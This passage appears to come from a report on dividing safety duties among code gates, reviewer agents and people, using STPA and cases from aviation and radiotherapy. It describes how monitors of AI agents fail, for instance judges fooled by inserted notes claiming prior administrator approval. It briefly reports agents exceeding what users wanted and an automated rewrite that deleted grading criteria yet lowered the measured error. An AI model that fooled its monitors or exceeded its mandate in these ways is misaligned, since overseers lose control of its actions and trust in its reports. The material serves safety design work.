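It is hard to tell which events an email is derived from, because a language model can draw on anything it has read. An email it writes after reading the whole calendar might contain information from any event. One option in the paper is to block all emails once the agent has listed the events. But if the agent has to list events to find a clash, that would also block the emails that the ordering rule requires. Another option, which seems better, is to hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email, so that it can't mention the appointment.

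Doshi and colleagues sort the enforcement into four tiers:

- Block: private data never flows into an email.
- Require: after each change, every attendee gets one email.
- Allow: the first email to each attendee after a change goes out without the user confirming that it is necessary.
- Confirm: the user decides whether an email may include private information.

Requiring an action is harder than blocking one. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate that approves or blocks each action before it happens can't guarantee that some later action will follow. Ray's example is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The gate can't reverse a payment that has gone through, and if it blocks payments, it also stops agents that would have sent the confirmation. In the calendar case, a gate could refuse everything else until the emails go out, but it couldn't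 make a stalled agent write them. The software would have to hold the calendar change until the emails are ready, or send a standard notice itself.

Code also needs information on which data are private and which tools send data elsewhere. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that makes this information optional. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to carry labels for what it can do, whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. Software could then block private data from any tool that writes outside the company and ask the user when a label reads "unsure". The rule would still depend on the judgement of whoever writes the labels, and one wrong label would defeat it every time the software relied on that label.

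To check the logic, Doshi and colleagues described the agent, its tools and the labels in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in formal logic. Alloy's analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email address when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. The agent could still move an event and email the participants under the rules. The check doesn't cover longer sequences, and it can't verify that a real tool's labels are correct. The design has been tested only in this small formal model, and the software that would intercept a real agent's tool calls was still only planned.

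### Guard models and fixed rules

It would be easier to have a second model check each outgoing email for sensitive details. Doshi and colleagues object that somebody would have to anticipate the leak first, and that the model might still miss what the appointment's title implies or block harmless messages. They accept that such checks make agents more reliable. But a model that usually catches leaks can still miss some, and a persistent attacker may need only one success.

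Anthropic's measurements support this view. It tested its reviewer for Claude Code on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but the drawbacks of each change it tried outweighed the benefits.

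False claims can also mislead judges. Ray added a short note to 35 descriptions of harmful tasks, saying that an administrator had already approved the task. For eight of the 11 models tested as judges, the share of harmful tasks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Ray also used two small models to screen a working agent's calls. One cut successful attacks from 45 to four in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. The other blocked only 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction that could be due to chance.

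In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the rules for three agents: an airline customer service agent, a car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). Simple checks were enough for 95% of those 93, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Only five needed information-flow or ordering rules, the two kinds in the calendar design, so most duties may be easier to enforce than that example suggests.

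The share varied from 17 of 18 requirements for the car to 34 of 57 for medical records. Some of the medical requirements came from an automated version of STPA, which produced 5,138 candidates. The researchers sampled and merged these down to 38. Another ten of the enforceable medical requirements never became code because they needed an expert, such as a pharmacist, to fill in details like the right dosage units for each drug.

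The researchers then ran the agents with the rules only in the prompt, and again with code enforcing them as well.

| Model and agent | Tasks with a violation, prompt only | Success, prompt only | Success with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, airline | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5, airline | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-5, car | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-5, medical records | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Violations fell to zero with code, but only because the study counted just those its code could detect and block. Success didn't fall, which is more informative. The airline gains in success could be chance, but the gains for the car and medical records are statistically significant. No arrangement included a reviewer agent, so the study can't show how many violations a good reviewer would have caught.

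These agents seem to have coped better with refusals than the ones in the verifier tax experiment. Hong, She and colleagues suggest that returning an error message naming the broken requirement helped. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested this more directly with mathematically verified rules. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard and 70.9% with a guard that explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. With unexplained refusals, success fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. None of the 1,702 calls the guard stopped took effect.

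The case for keeping a model is that many duties depend on meaning. Hong, She and colleagues found four kinds that their code couldn't enforce: using the right tone, not making things up, following a procedure in conversation, and applying common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could withhold compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but then a customer who wrote "I'd like something for my trouble" would get nothing.

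Ray makes a similar distinction for an assistant that handles emails and payments. Code can enforce a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient and stop all messages after the user withdraws permission. Enforcing a ban on emailing personal data to strangers requires recognising personal data, and whatever does that will sometimes be wrong. The calendar rule avoids this problem only because a calendar already lists each event's attendees.

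Fixed rules can fail by leaving cases out. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into gates. With one exception, the remaining violations came from clauses, or uses of a clause, that the generated rules omitted. People can list and fill such gaps, whereas a model's misses are harder to predict.

A rule can also work exactly as written and produce nonsense. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model kept rewriting the instructions of another model that graded software. One rewrite deleted the grading criteria. The grader's answers no longer contained scores, so the software fell back on a fixed rule and recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. This happened to be closer to the human average than the grader's real scores, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the software adopted that rewrite.

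Wahi still gives fixed checks authority over the model. A change needs approval from both, and the model cannot override a rejection by the checks. The model is needed because no fixed check can tell whether a new instruction contains a general lesson or just a memorised answer. The same order of authority would suit a gate and a reviewer agent, provided somebody also checks what the gate does when the information it expects is missing.

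### Designing controllers that don't exist yet

Many AI products have almost no controllers to divide duties among. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) use hazards to design new controllers. For a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, they used GPT-4o to help list 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. For each hazard, they looked for ways to prevent it, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause a loss, or make the loss milder. This gave 10 to 15 ideas per hazard. They pursued three hazards: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent.

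The first fix for the lack of monitoring was a dashboard. Applying steps three and four to the new design showed that nothing made anyone look at the dashboard, spot a problem on it, or keep checking it after a run of false alarms. The revised design has automatic alerts, a process for tracking and removing false ones, and a named person who checks in with the operator every month, a job that a second model reading the chatbot's recommendations could not have done.

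The analysts might have noticed the problem sooner if they had defined the hazard as a dangerous state, such as "the chatbot keeps recommending a dangerous trail". That would have directed their attention to who would find out, and how quickly. Instead, they wrote that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which names a missing solution.

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a proposal from Amazon Robotics, comes closer to a complete allocation of duties. It applies STPA to warehouse robots that move among people at up to two metres per second. In the starting design, the safety logic can only let a robot continue or trigger an emergency stop, and the human operator sees only periodic logs. The analysis identifies nine unsafe control actions, such as failing to slow down when a person is within two metres, or starting to move again while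 someone is still 0.8 metres away.

From these, Negri derives eight requirements and a new controller, the Runtime Safety Supervisor, between the operator and the robot's navigation system. One part of the supervisor checks for failing sensors and for conditions unlike those the AI was trained on. Another predicts what is about to happen, and a third selects from graded responses so the robot can slow down before it has to stop.

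The form of a requirement depends on who or what must meet it. The AI that detects people and obstacles must catch at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios. The software that transmits safety commands must deliver every one within 50 milliseconds. If a safety indicator worsens by more than 5%, the operator must start an investigation within 24 hours. The detector is not required to be perfect, nor the operator to react within 50 milliseconds, because neither could do so.

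These duties also depend on one another. Code can hold a robot to one metre per second when a person is within two metres, but only if the detector has seen the person. In one of Negri's scenarios, the detector fails because the workers are wearing yellow vests, which its training did not prepare it for. A duty that looks exact may therefore contain a judgement, which needs its own requirement.

Negri concludes in the slides that the new design satisfies "8 out of 8" requirements, meaning that each requirement has some part of the design assigned to it on paper. In March 2026 the analysis, design and simulation were still in progress, and Amazon had not yet scheduled the 30-day pilot with ten robots.

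Even on paper, the mapping assigns UCA-7 to the wrong owner. UCA-7 is a failure to reroute a robot whose path leads into a restricted zone because its map is out of date. The list that matches requirements to UCAs gives only one for it, the operator's duty to monitor the indicators and investigate within 24 hours. Another table groups UCA-7 with five more requirements, but none of them requires the route planner to reroute the robot. By the time the operator investigates, the robot could have been in the restricted zone for most of a day. Checking only that every UCA has an owner would miss this problem.

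### When nobody can list what the agent will do

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) contrasts its approach with rules derived from STPA, which require designers to list the hazards in advance. This is a serious objection if the agent chooses its own steps as it goes, though less serious for a warehouse robot with a short list of commands. In the paper's approach, the agent submits each action as a proposal with a justification. Separate software then checks the proposal against a set of policies and the current state of the system before the action is carried out.

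In a test on simulated cloud computing operations, this software blocked all 2,500 unsafe proposals. Fixed policies, such as a ban on deleting active production databases, stopped 93% of them. The rest failed a check that compared the agent's justification with the facts. For example, an agent might propose shutting down a machine because it is supposedly overloaded when its load is only 15%.

So most of the protection came from rules people had written beforehand. Checking those rules against the live system is a good idea, but STPA's constraints need that check too. Autobrake can meet the constraint "must not brake during a normal takeoff" only if it receives information about whether the aircraft is taking off. He and Yu also assume that their software has all the information it needs to judge each action, but identifying that information takes the kind of analysis they hoped to avoid.

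The objection still applies to their policies and to STPA's rules. Doshi and colleagues respond by restricting agents to narrow tasks, where a short list of tools makes precise requirements possible. In the survey by Hong, She and colleagues, none of the 55 safety benchmarks for general-purpose agents set verifiable rules for the agent's behaviour across tasks, but five of the 25 for specialised agents did. Narrow tasks evidently make such rules possible, though most designers of narrow benchmarks hadn't written them.

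Coding agents are useful largely because they can do many kinds of tasks, and even exact rules about which commands they may run can leave them almost unrestricted. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed either every shell command or any program in a language such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, though it looks narrower, because a Python program can do nearly anything. *LEANGUARD* has the same difficulty and classes shell commands as tools whose effects it can't determine.

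For these agents, limiting effects is more practical than listing commands. STPA already defines hazards as states of the system, so "the repository has lost work that nobody else has a copy of" remains a usable hazard however many commands could cause it. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without review because developers can inspect the edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Commands with wider effects go to the reviewer. This reduces how much anyone has to predict, though an open-ended agent remains unpredictable.

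### A rule for allocating duties

The evidence supports a fairly simple rule. A duty belongs to code if its condition is exact and software can observe the relevant facts. It belongs to a reviewer agent if it depends on meaning or context. It belongs to a person if reasonable people could disagree about the answer, or if a mistake would be serious and impossible to undo.

Code is the first choice because it applies the same rule every time and persuasion can't change its result. But *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) finds that coded gates help only when the system's state is enough to determine whether an action breaks the policy, the tool would otherwise permit the violation, and the agent's tasks include situations where it might commit one. For example, a gate against cancelling departed flights adds nothing if the booking system already blocks those cancellations.

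A reviewer agent can interpret emails and vague requests thousands of times a day. Its errors are tolerable where something else limits the damage, such as a later gate or a way to undo the action.

A person can accept a risk on behalf of those who would bear it, and may know things that aren't in any record. But people have limited attention. Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans it presents. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers stopped about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People should therefore get a few decisions that are large enough to think about. This also means that being impossible to undo isn't enough reason for an action to require a person's approval. Emails can't be unsent, but a person who had to approve every one would soon stop reading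 them.

Many duties need splitting before anyone can allocate them. For the calendar agent, the result might be:

| Duty | Holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an event's details from people who aren't attending it | Code | The list of attendees settles it |
| Hold each change until there is an email for every attendee | Code | Software can count the emails |
| Check that an email doesn't hint at something private the user said in conversation | Reviewer agent | Conversations have no list of attendees, and hints depend on wording |
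| Decide whether an important meeting should give way to a private appointment | The user | Only the user can weigh the two |
| Decide whether to reveal the private reason | The user | It is the user's privacy, and nobody can take the email back |

Dividing these duties also means deciding who can overrule whom. Claude Code's reviewer can't approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. Neither the worker nor the reviewer can override the refusal, and a person can do so only by a deliberate act.

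## What the method found in aviation

Aviation divided duties between people and software long before AI agents existed. Pilots monitor the automation, the automation guards against some of the pilots' mistakes, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Engineers also have established methods for finding hazards in these arrangements, so aviation is a good place to test whether STPA finds unassigned duties that other methods miss. Nearly all comparisons of STPA with those methods come from STPA's developers and their colleagues.

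### Wheel brakes and the standard assessment

Manufacturers of civil aircraft usually follow ARP 4761, SAE's safety assessment guidelines. Analysts list the ways each function could fail, rate the severity of each failure and set a maximum probability for it. They use fault trees and similar techniques to show that the design stays below that maximum. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (Fleming, Thomas and Leveson, 2015) applies STPA to the wheel brake system that the guidelines use as a worked example.

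The main controllers are the flight crew and the brake computer, and ARP 4761 leaves both out of its failure calculations. According to *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, 2016), STPA covers both the crew and the software, while ARP 4761 treats the crew mainly as people who will cope when hardware fails and relies on a separate standard to make sure that programmers develop the software carefully.

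The two methods therefore produce different kinds of requirement. In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson gives a traditional example, which is that accidental braking of all wheels after V1 during takeoff must occur on fewer than five flights in a billion. The handbook's STPA constraint for the same danger is that Autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff. The traditional requirement limits how often the event may happen, while the STPA constraint limits what the brake computer may do, so a programmer can implement it and a tester can try to make the computer violate it.

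Leveson objects to the probabilities because nobody can verify them until there has been an accident. The slides give the target for battery fires on the Boeing 787 as one in ten million flight hours in one place and one in a billion in another. Two fires occurred in the first 50,000 hours, a far higher rate than either target.

The mailing-list thread *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* quotes a longer report on the same comparison, which concluded that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. In a reply, Ladkin (2014), a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, agreed that traditional methods miss important hazards, such as the software error that caused a Malaysian Airlines Boeing 777 to change pitch uncommanded near Perth in 2005.

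But Ladkin was wary of drawing general conclusions from a worked example, because almost anyone with a new technique can improve on a published one. In 2010, for example, the computer scientist Daniel Jackson used Alloy to analyse an example from one of Leveson's books and found problems that STPA had missed. A member of Ladkin's group then began a third kind of analysis and found some that Jackson seemed to have missed. Ladkin thought engineers could improve a great deal just by adding completeness checks to the methods they already use.

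This criticism seems fair. The brake comparison shows that ARP 4761 leaves out the crew and the software, but it can't show that STPA is the best way to cover them.

### Permission to climb over the ocean

In the second comparison, one party needs another's approval, which is closer to a reviewer agent's position. Over the oceans, air traffic control (ATC) keeps aircraft far apart, so one aircraft can prevent another from climbing to a better altitude. The in-trail procedure (ITP) lets a crew use onboard equipment to check its distance and speed relative to nearby aircraft, then ask ATC for permission to climb or descend past them. The official safety analysis is in DO-312, a document from the aviation standards body RTCA. *Safety Assurance in NextGen* (Fleming, Spencer and colleagues, 2012), a report for NASA, applied STPA to the same procedure. Its co-authors included Leveson and an employee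 of the avionics company Honeywell.

Leveson's slides give separate lists of constraints for the crew and for ATC. The main ones fit side by side:

| Subject | Flight crew | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Must not start before ATC approves | Must approve only the aircraft that asked |
| Criteria for a safe manoeuvre | Must not start if they are not met | Must not approve if they are not met |
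| Timing | Must start immediately after approval, unless that would be dangerous | Must not approve too early or too late |
| Stopping | Must not continue if it becomes dangerous, and must not abort unnecessarily | Must order an abort immediately when one is needed, and must not order an unnecessary one that brings aircraft too close |

ATC must check the criteria before approving, and the crew must check them again before starting, even with ATC's approval, because the other aircraft may have changed speed in between. Two reviewers' duties can usefully overlap for the same reason.

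The constraints on stopping are also useful for designing reviewers. Blocking an action isn't always safe. For example, an aircraft that abandons a climb halfway may end up too close to another one. If a reviewer agent can interrupt a database migration or a bank transfer, its instructions need to cover what happens to the part that has already gone through.

One entry in the crew's list requires that the crew receive positive notification on reaching the requested altitude, since leveling off too high or too low creates a hazard. This is a duty for someone else, most obviously the designer of the cockpit equipment, but the slide doesn't name anyone. An analyst can therefore follow STPA and still write a requirement without assigning it to anyone. ATC's list has a smaller gap, with a note that "too early or too late" still needs actual time limits.

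It is hard to judge how much of this was new. *Safety Assessment of Complex, Software-Intensive Systems* (Leveson, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) makes the modest claim that STPA produced "some additional safety requirements" beyond those in DO-312. The slides don't mark which constraints were additional, and pilots already know at least one of the constraints, that a climb needs approval.

### A helicopter on battery power

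Abrecht and colleagues give more detail about what STPA added. They analysed the warnings, cautions and advisories on the UH-60MU, a version of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. The aircraft has more than 200 such alerts, so they covered only those for the electrical system and the flight controls. They then compared their results with an independent assessment that had applied ARP 4761 and a US military standard to the same helicopter. Leveson was again one of the authors, and most of the others were MIT students.

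The controllers were the flight crew, the cockpit systems that select which alerts to display, and the automatic controls. The analysis found 126 unsafe control actions, 68 of which involved the crew's use of the cockpit controls.

In one of these, the generators have failed and the helicopter is running on its batteries, but the crew doesn't switch off enough equipment to leave time for a safe landing. The manuals already included instructions to land as soon as possible and disconnect unnecessary equipment, but they didn't specify which equipment was unnecessary or how much power each item used. A duty given without the information needed to carry it out is one of the two forms a missing constraint can take.

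Abrecht and colleagues turned this into requirements for several parties. The writers of the operator's manual should rank mission equipment by power consumption. The designers of the cockpit display should show how long the batteries will last with the equipment now running. Crews should be trained to land on minimal power.

Another example is the rotor blade de-icing system, which needs power from an auxiliary generator if a main generator fails. The official assessment noted that chafing could stop the auxiliary generator from starting, and left the problem open. STPA showed that the blades could also go without de-icing when the auxiliary generator works. The crew might acknowledge a generator failure in clear weather, fly into icing conditions later and not think to switch on the auxiliary generator. Similarly, a reviewer agent could have good reason to dismiss a warning early in a long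 task, but never return to it when it becomes relevant.

The official assessment also rated some failures as marginal, including loss of the altitude reading in poor visibility and loss of communication, because it considered them one at a time. Either could be far more serious in combination with other problems. Abrecht and colleagues point to a Black Hawk lost to friendly fire in 1994, where investigators cited loss of communication as an important cause.

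They report that STPA found every hazard in the official assessment for these two subsystems, plus "many more" hazards and causes, but they don't say how many. Part of the difference comes from what each team set out to examine. *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (2024), a set of slides on NASA's server, points out that the analyst chooses the scope of an STPA. An analysis that includes the crew's beliefs will find more causes than one that assumes the crew will respond correctly. Still, the battery requirements are specific, take little to implement, and fix an omission in the manuals.

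### An aircraft flown by a neural network

In July 2023 the US Air Force flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of AI agents. Engineers had trained the agents in simulation by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards for its actions. A separate programme had developed the aircraft. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes how the 40th Flight Test Squadron used STPA before the flight tests.

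The analysts didn't try to understand the network. They assumed it could do anything at any time, and asked whether the people and software around it could handle the result. Nobody was on board to act as a safety pilot, so several parties shared that job:

| Controller | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Test conductor | Start the next part of the test, call off the test, order a recovery, keep the aircraft clear of weather and traffic |
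| Remote pilot | Turn autonomy mode on or off, fly the aircraft, start a recovery |
| Autonomy operator | Load the agent's task, disable the agent |
| Chase pilot, in another aircraft | Report weather and nearby aircraft by radio |
| Command limiters | Keep each of the agent's commands between a minimum and a maximum |
| Auto-disable | Switch the agent off if speed or altitude passes a limit |
| Transition software | Level the aircraft, steady its speed and give control to the remote pilot |

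The team also set abort limits at which someone had to disable the agent manually, and briefed everyone on the unsafe things the agent might do. With this many safeguards, an engineer might reasonably have expected few problems.

Bowers and Thomas report that the command limiters checked each command separately, so they couldn't stop a dangerous combination of permitted commands. The limiters also kept no history, so the agent could swing the aircraft back and forth more and more violently without ever exceeding a limit. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres as well as excessive commands. A gate that approves an AI agent's payments one at a time has the same weakness if it never adds them up.

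Testers couldn't easily change the auto-disable function's limits, so they would have had to fly the aircraft up to the real limits to find out whether the function worked. The recommendation was to make the limits adjustable and involve testers earlier in the design.

The third problem was that the remote pilot, who was responsible for taking over from the agent, had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. A display showed whether autonomy mode was on, but the mode could be on without the agent being in control. Bowers and Thomas recommended an unambiguous indication of the agent's status. As with the helicopter's batteries, the analysis showed what someone needed to know to carry out a duty they already had.

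Thomas illustrates the danger with an example based on the X-47B, a drone that can land on aircraft carriers. The drone is sliding sideways at altitude, and its software infers that the crosswind is too strong for landing. It abandons the approach even though fuel is low. The remote operator has a ground report that the wind is fine, so they expect the drone to land and don't send the command that would force it to. Telling it to try again would only lead to another aborted landing. Both controllers' decisions are reasonable given the information each has. The solution is to show the operator the drone's wind estimate and give the software a wind measurement from the ground.

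The XQ-58A's design was already settled when the analysis began, so the team had to deal with some problems by adding or changing test procedures. Bowers and Thomas call these fixes "band-aids" and recommend using STPA during design. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes using it that way for another neural-network autopilot, designed for formation flying. The analysis helped the team develop the software that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area.

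Thomas and Young say the Air Force work took about one to two weeks. Bowers and Thomas list three sessions of four, five and two days, a total of 11 days including training. That is quick for a novel aircraft, though neither set of slides gives the number of people involved. No second team used another method for comparison, so experienced testers might have found the same three problems without STPA.

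### Where regulators stand

Aviation regulators have been interested in STPA for years but have not formally adopted it. *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results* (2013), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), considered STPA for early modelling of new air traffic concepts and as a possible tool for the FAA's own safety analysis.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a larger exercise. Experts from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the UN's civil aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard process. They then compared both sets of results with problems that had emerged in operation, which neither team had known about. The experts found real flaws that the earlier teams had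 overlooked.

This is a better test than reworking a published example, because events in service had shown which dangers were real. But such a test needs a system that has had problems, so it gives little evidence of how often STPA raises concerns about a sound design. Much of the rest of the report is opinion. For example, most of the experts believed that STPA would have caught the automation and human factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current methods, but they said so years after two crashes had made those problems well known. A developer of STPA and a sponsor of the project wrote the report.

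The experts recommended making STPA part of safety assessments, but their findings are not FAA policy. In July 2024 the FAA had no guidance for manufacturers that wanted to submit an STPA-based analysis, and its staff lacked specific enough criteria for reviewing one. The experts also found that manufacturers have little reason to tell a regulator about new hazards they find with a new method if the regulator doesn't require that method, because the disclosure could delay certification.

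SAE has since published the J3307 standard, but it doesn't require any regulator to accept an STPA. Companies can meanwhile use STPA alongside the established methods. *A Structured and Comprehensive Air Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2022) describes how the helicopter manufacturer Bell combined it with ARP 4761 and the military standard on a US Army programme, and reports that this made hazard identification more complete.

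### What carries over to AI reviewers

The in-trail procedure specifies who approves the manoeuvre and who carries it out, and both parties know who can stop it and when stopping would itself be dangerous. Designers can write down the same things for a worker agent and its reviewers with almost no effort.

They can also require confirmation that a command has taken effect. The crew of a climbing aircraft needs to know that it has reached the new altitude, and the XQ-58A's pilot needed to know whether the agent was flying the aircraft. A "blocked" status in a reviewer's log is similar to the autonomy mode display, because it may show only that the reviewer sent a rejection. The reviewer therefore needs a report from the system that would have carried out the action.

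The XQ-58A is most useful as an example of how to handle handovers. When the agent loses control of the aircraft, software levels it and steadies its speed before the remote pilot takes over, and the pilot sees the reason for an automatic shutdown. The crew members also acknowledge the test conductor's instructions. When a reviewer escalates a case, software could do much the same by pausing the worker, finishing or undoing any half-completed step, giving the reason and keeping the case open until a named person accepts it. Many escalations today probably only add a message to a queue.

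Other parts of aviation's approach depend on things that AI agents lack. A crew that aborts an in-trail climb must follow the published contingency procedures for that region. A coding agent that has to stop halfway through an unfamiliar job seldom has an equivalent. The assumption that the XQ-58A's agent could do anything also covered only a few actions, because the agent could only command roll, vertical acceleration and throttle, request control and switch itself off. A coding agent can take far more actions.

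Aircraft makers also have to show regulators that their equipment meets its requirements, and a command limiter applies the same limits on every flight. There is no similar assurance that a reviewer agent will meet its requirements or apply the same checks in every review.

Trained crews may be the hardest part of the aviation system to replace. Ranking equipment in a helicopter manual is a good fix because pilots study the manual and practise emergencies. Adding a paragraph to a reviewer agent's prompt may not work as well. In the verifier tax experiment, giving reviewers the company's written policy did not lead to more safely completed tasks. A duty that an airline can leave to a trained pilot may therefore need a gate behind it when it is given to a reviewer agent.

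## What the method found in medicine

The best-documented medical use of STPA is in radiotherapy, where many staff spend much of their time checking each other's work. A physicist checks the treatment plan, a doctor approves it, and the therapist who starts the machine confirms that the right patient is on the table. Their role is similar to that of several reviewers checking one worker agent's output.

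In adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan the patient during the treatment session and make a new plan to fit that day's anatomy. The patient waits on the treatment table, so every check has to be quick.

### One hospital's 496 unsafe control actions

Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston installed an adaptive treatment machine called Ethos in 2022. The machine and the hospital's patient record software came from different companies, and the staff knew of no published hazard analysis for that combination. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) describe their own analysis in *Systems-theoretic process analysis of a CT-guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*. The team consisted of four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists, who help to plan the radiation dose. None of the seven had used Ethos for adaptive treatment before.

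The analysts listed 119 control actions, from ordering the first scan to recording the finished treatment, and found 496 unsafe control actions (UCAs). Of these, 448 could delay or strain the work and 262 could cause radiation to be delivered incorrectly, with some capable of both. Delay matters because the patient's anatomy can change soon after staff make a plan, and the plan may then no longer fit. Many of the UCAs arose where staff had to move information by hand between two companies' systems.

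The team then rated how likely the hospital's existing checks were to detect each UCA.

| Detectability | UCAs | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| High | 257 | An existing check would detect it |
| Medium | 144 | An existing check might detect it, but nobody designed the check for that purpose |
| Low | 95 | Existing checks would probably miss it |

In one low-rated UCA, a therapist didn't copy a patient's setup instructions into Ethos, either because they forgot or didn't know where to enter them. Many mistakes in outlining the tumour and organs on the day's scan got a medium rating because a doctor looks at the outlines before the machine makes the new plan. The team looked for remedies for the 239 UCAs with a medium or low rating and relied on the existing checks for the other 257.

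An analyst can use this screen to find gaps in a set of AI reviewers by writing beside each of the worker's UCAs which reviewer or gate has the job of catching it. In the first sketch of the refill clinic, a worker opening the wrong patient's chart would get a high rating, because checking identity is reviewer B's job. A medicine that has stopped working would get a medium rating, because reviewer A might notice it but had no instruction to check for it. An order that changed after approval would get a low rating. If the reviewers' only instruction is to check that an action is safe, nearly every UCA gets a medium rating.

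Foote and colleagues finished the list of UCAs before applying the screen, so they kept to Leveson and Thomas's rule that a safeguard is never a reason to leave out a UCA. But the screen depends on the team's opinion of the checks, which can miss mistakes they ought to detect. If many high ratings depend on the same check, one weakness in it could make all of them unreliable. AI developers can test their ratings more easily than a hospital can, by giving the reviewer an example of each UCA and counting how many it catches.

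### More people checking

Most of the remedies were new duties for people:

- All staff who take part in adaptive treatment must qualify through a training programme.
- Only physicists with that training may check adaptive plans, and they do so before the doctor's review.
- A physicist leads a short team meeting before each treatment.
- After the treatment, the physicist writes a note for the next team.
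- A second trained physicist reviews every fraction (the dose given in one session) afterwards.

The last of these comes too late to change that day's dose, but it doesn't keep the patient waiting and could catch a mistake before the next session.

Automation was the least used of the seven kinds of remedy. Ethos already automates much of the work, and many of the UCAs came from people not reviewing its output. Still, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that an automated checking tool could find errors that staff would miss in outlines or plans. They also expect some of the new duties to become unnecessary once adaptive treatment is routine.

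It is unclear how much safer this work made patients. Foote and colleagues couldn't measure its effect on error rates because treatments began during the study, while the team was still revising the procedures and the analysis. They report that unsafe actions still occurred, but believe the new duties limited the harm by making staff more aware of weak points.

The team reports that nobody saw an unlisted UCA in more than 600 fractions. This is encouraging, but the team was adding its experience from the first year of treatments to the analysis, so the list wasn't purely a prediction. A German team that had analysed Ethos with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) revisited its original list after a year. It found that some of its concerns didn't apply and that several failures it hadn't anticipated had occurred.

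### Letting clinicians choose what is interesting

*A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) examines a radiotherapy machine that takes an X-ray image every few seconds during treatment and adjusts the beam to follow a moving tumour. Four physicists from outside the hospital did most of the analysis, and a team of physicists and therapists from the hospital's radiotherapy department reviewed it.

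Their model was coarser than the one in Boston, with 21 control actions and 108 UCAs, but they examined causes in more detail. They used the broad scenarios Thomas proposed in 2024 to write 595 causal scenarios. For example, a therapist might not enter a patient's tracking settings when loading the plan because the defaults seem good enough, or because a colleague recorded the right settings in the wrong place. The therapist might also enter the settings without saving them, or the machine might return to the defaults before treatment starts.

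Working out remedies for all 595 scenarios would have taken too long, so the outside team asked the clinicians to rate each one from one to ten for how interesting it was. A scenario was interesting if existing checks didn't cover it, if it was new or specific to the tracking system, or if it would be hard to fix. The team sorted the answers into five groups. Only the 61 scenarios in the top two groups went forward, which left out 94 in the next two and 440 "uninteresting" ones.

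The ratings did direct attention to the new technology. About 15% of the scenarios that directly involved the tracking system went forward, compared with 8% of the rest. The department decided to test how sensitive the tracking is to its settings, write guidance on choosing them, and work out how best to record changes. The manufacturer's manual also identifies a risk from these settings, which supports the finding but suggests that the department could have reached it with less work.

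The drawback is that the ratings may have discarded scenarios that mattered. Many of the 440 scenarios were uninteresting because current practice already dealt with them, but the study was not designed to test whether current practice worked. A familiar check that had stopped working without anyone noticing would have been grouped with the reliable ones.

Interest also has little to do with severity. Treating the wrong patient is the first hazard on the list, but staff who follow an identity procedure every day might well find its failures dull. Hindmarsh and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings were subjective and influenced by recent experience with the machine, which would lower the ratings of rare failures.

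Every large STPA needs some way of choosing which scenarios to pursue. The hospital in Boston asked whether a particular check would detect a particular mistake, which is a better question than whether the mistake is interesting because people can test the answer. Engineers who rated scenarios for an AI agent by how interesting they were would probably prefer an ingenious attack to a mistyped customer number. They should at least have to name the check that covers a scenario before they drop it.

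### Comparing STPA with the usual method

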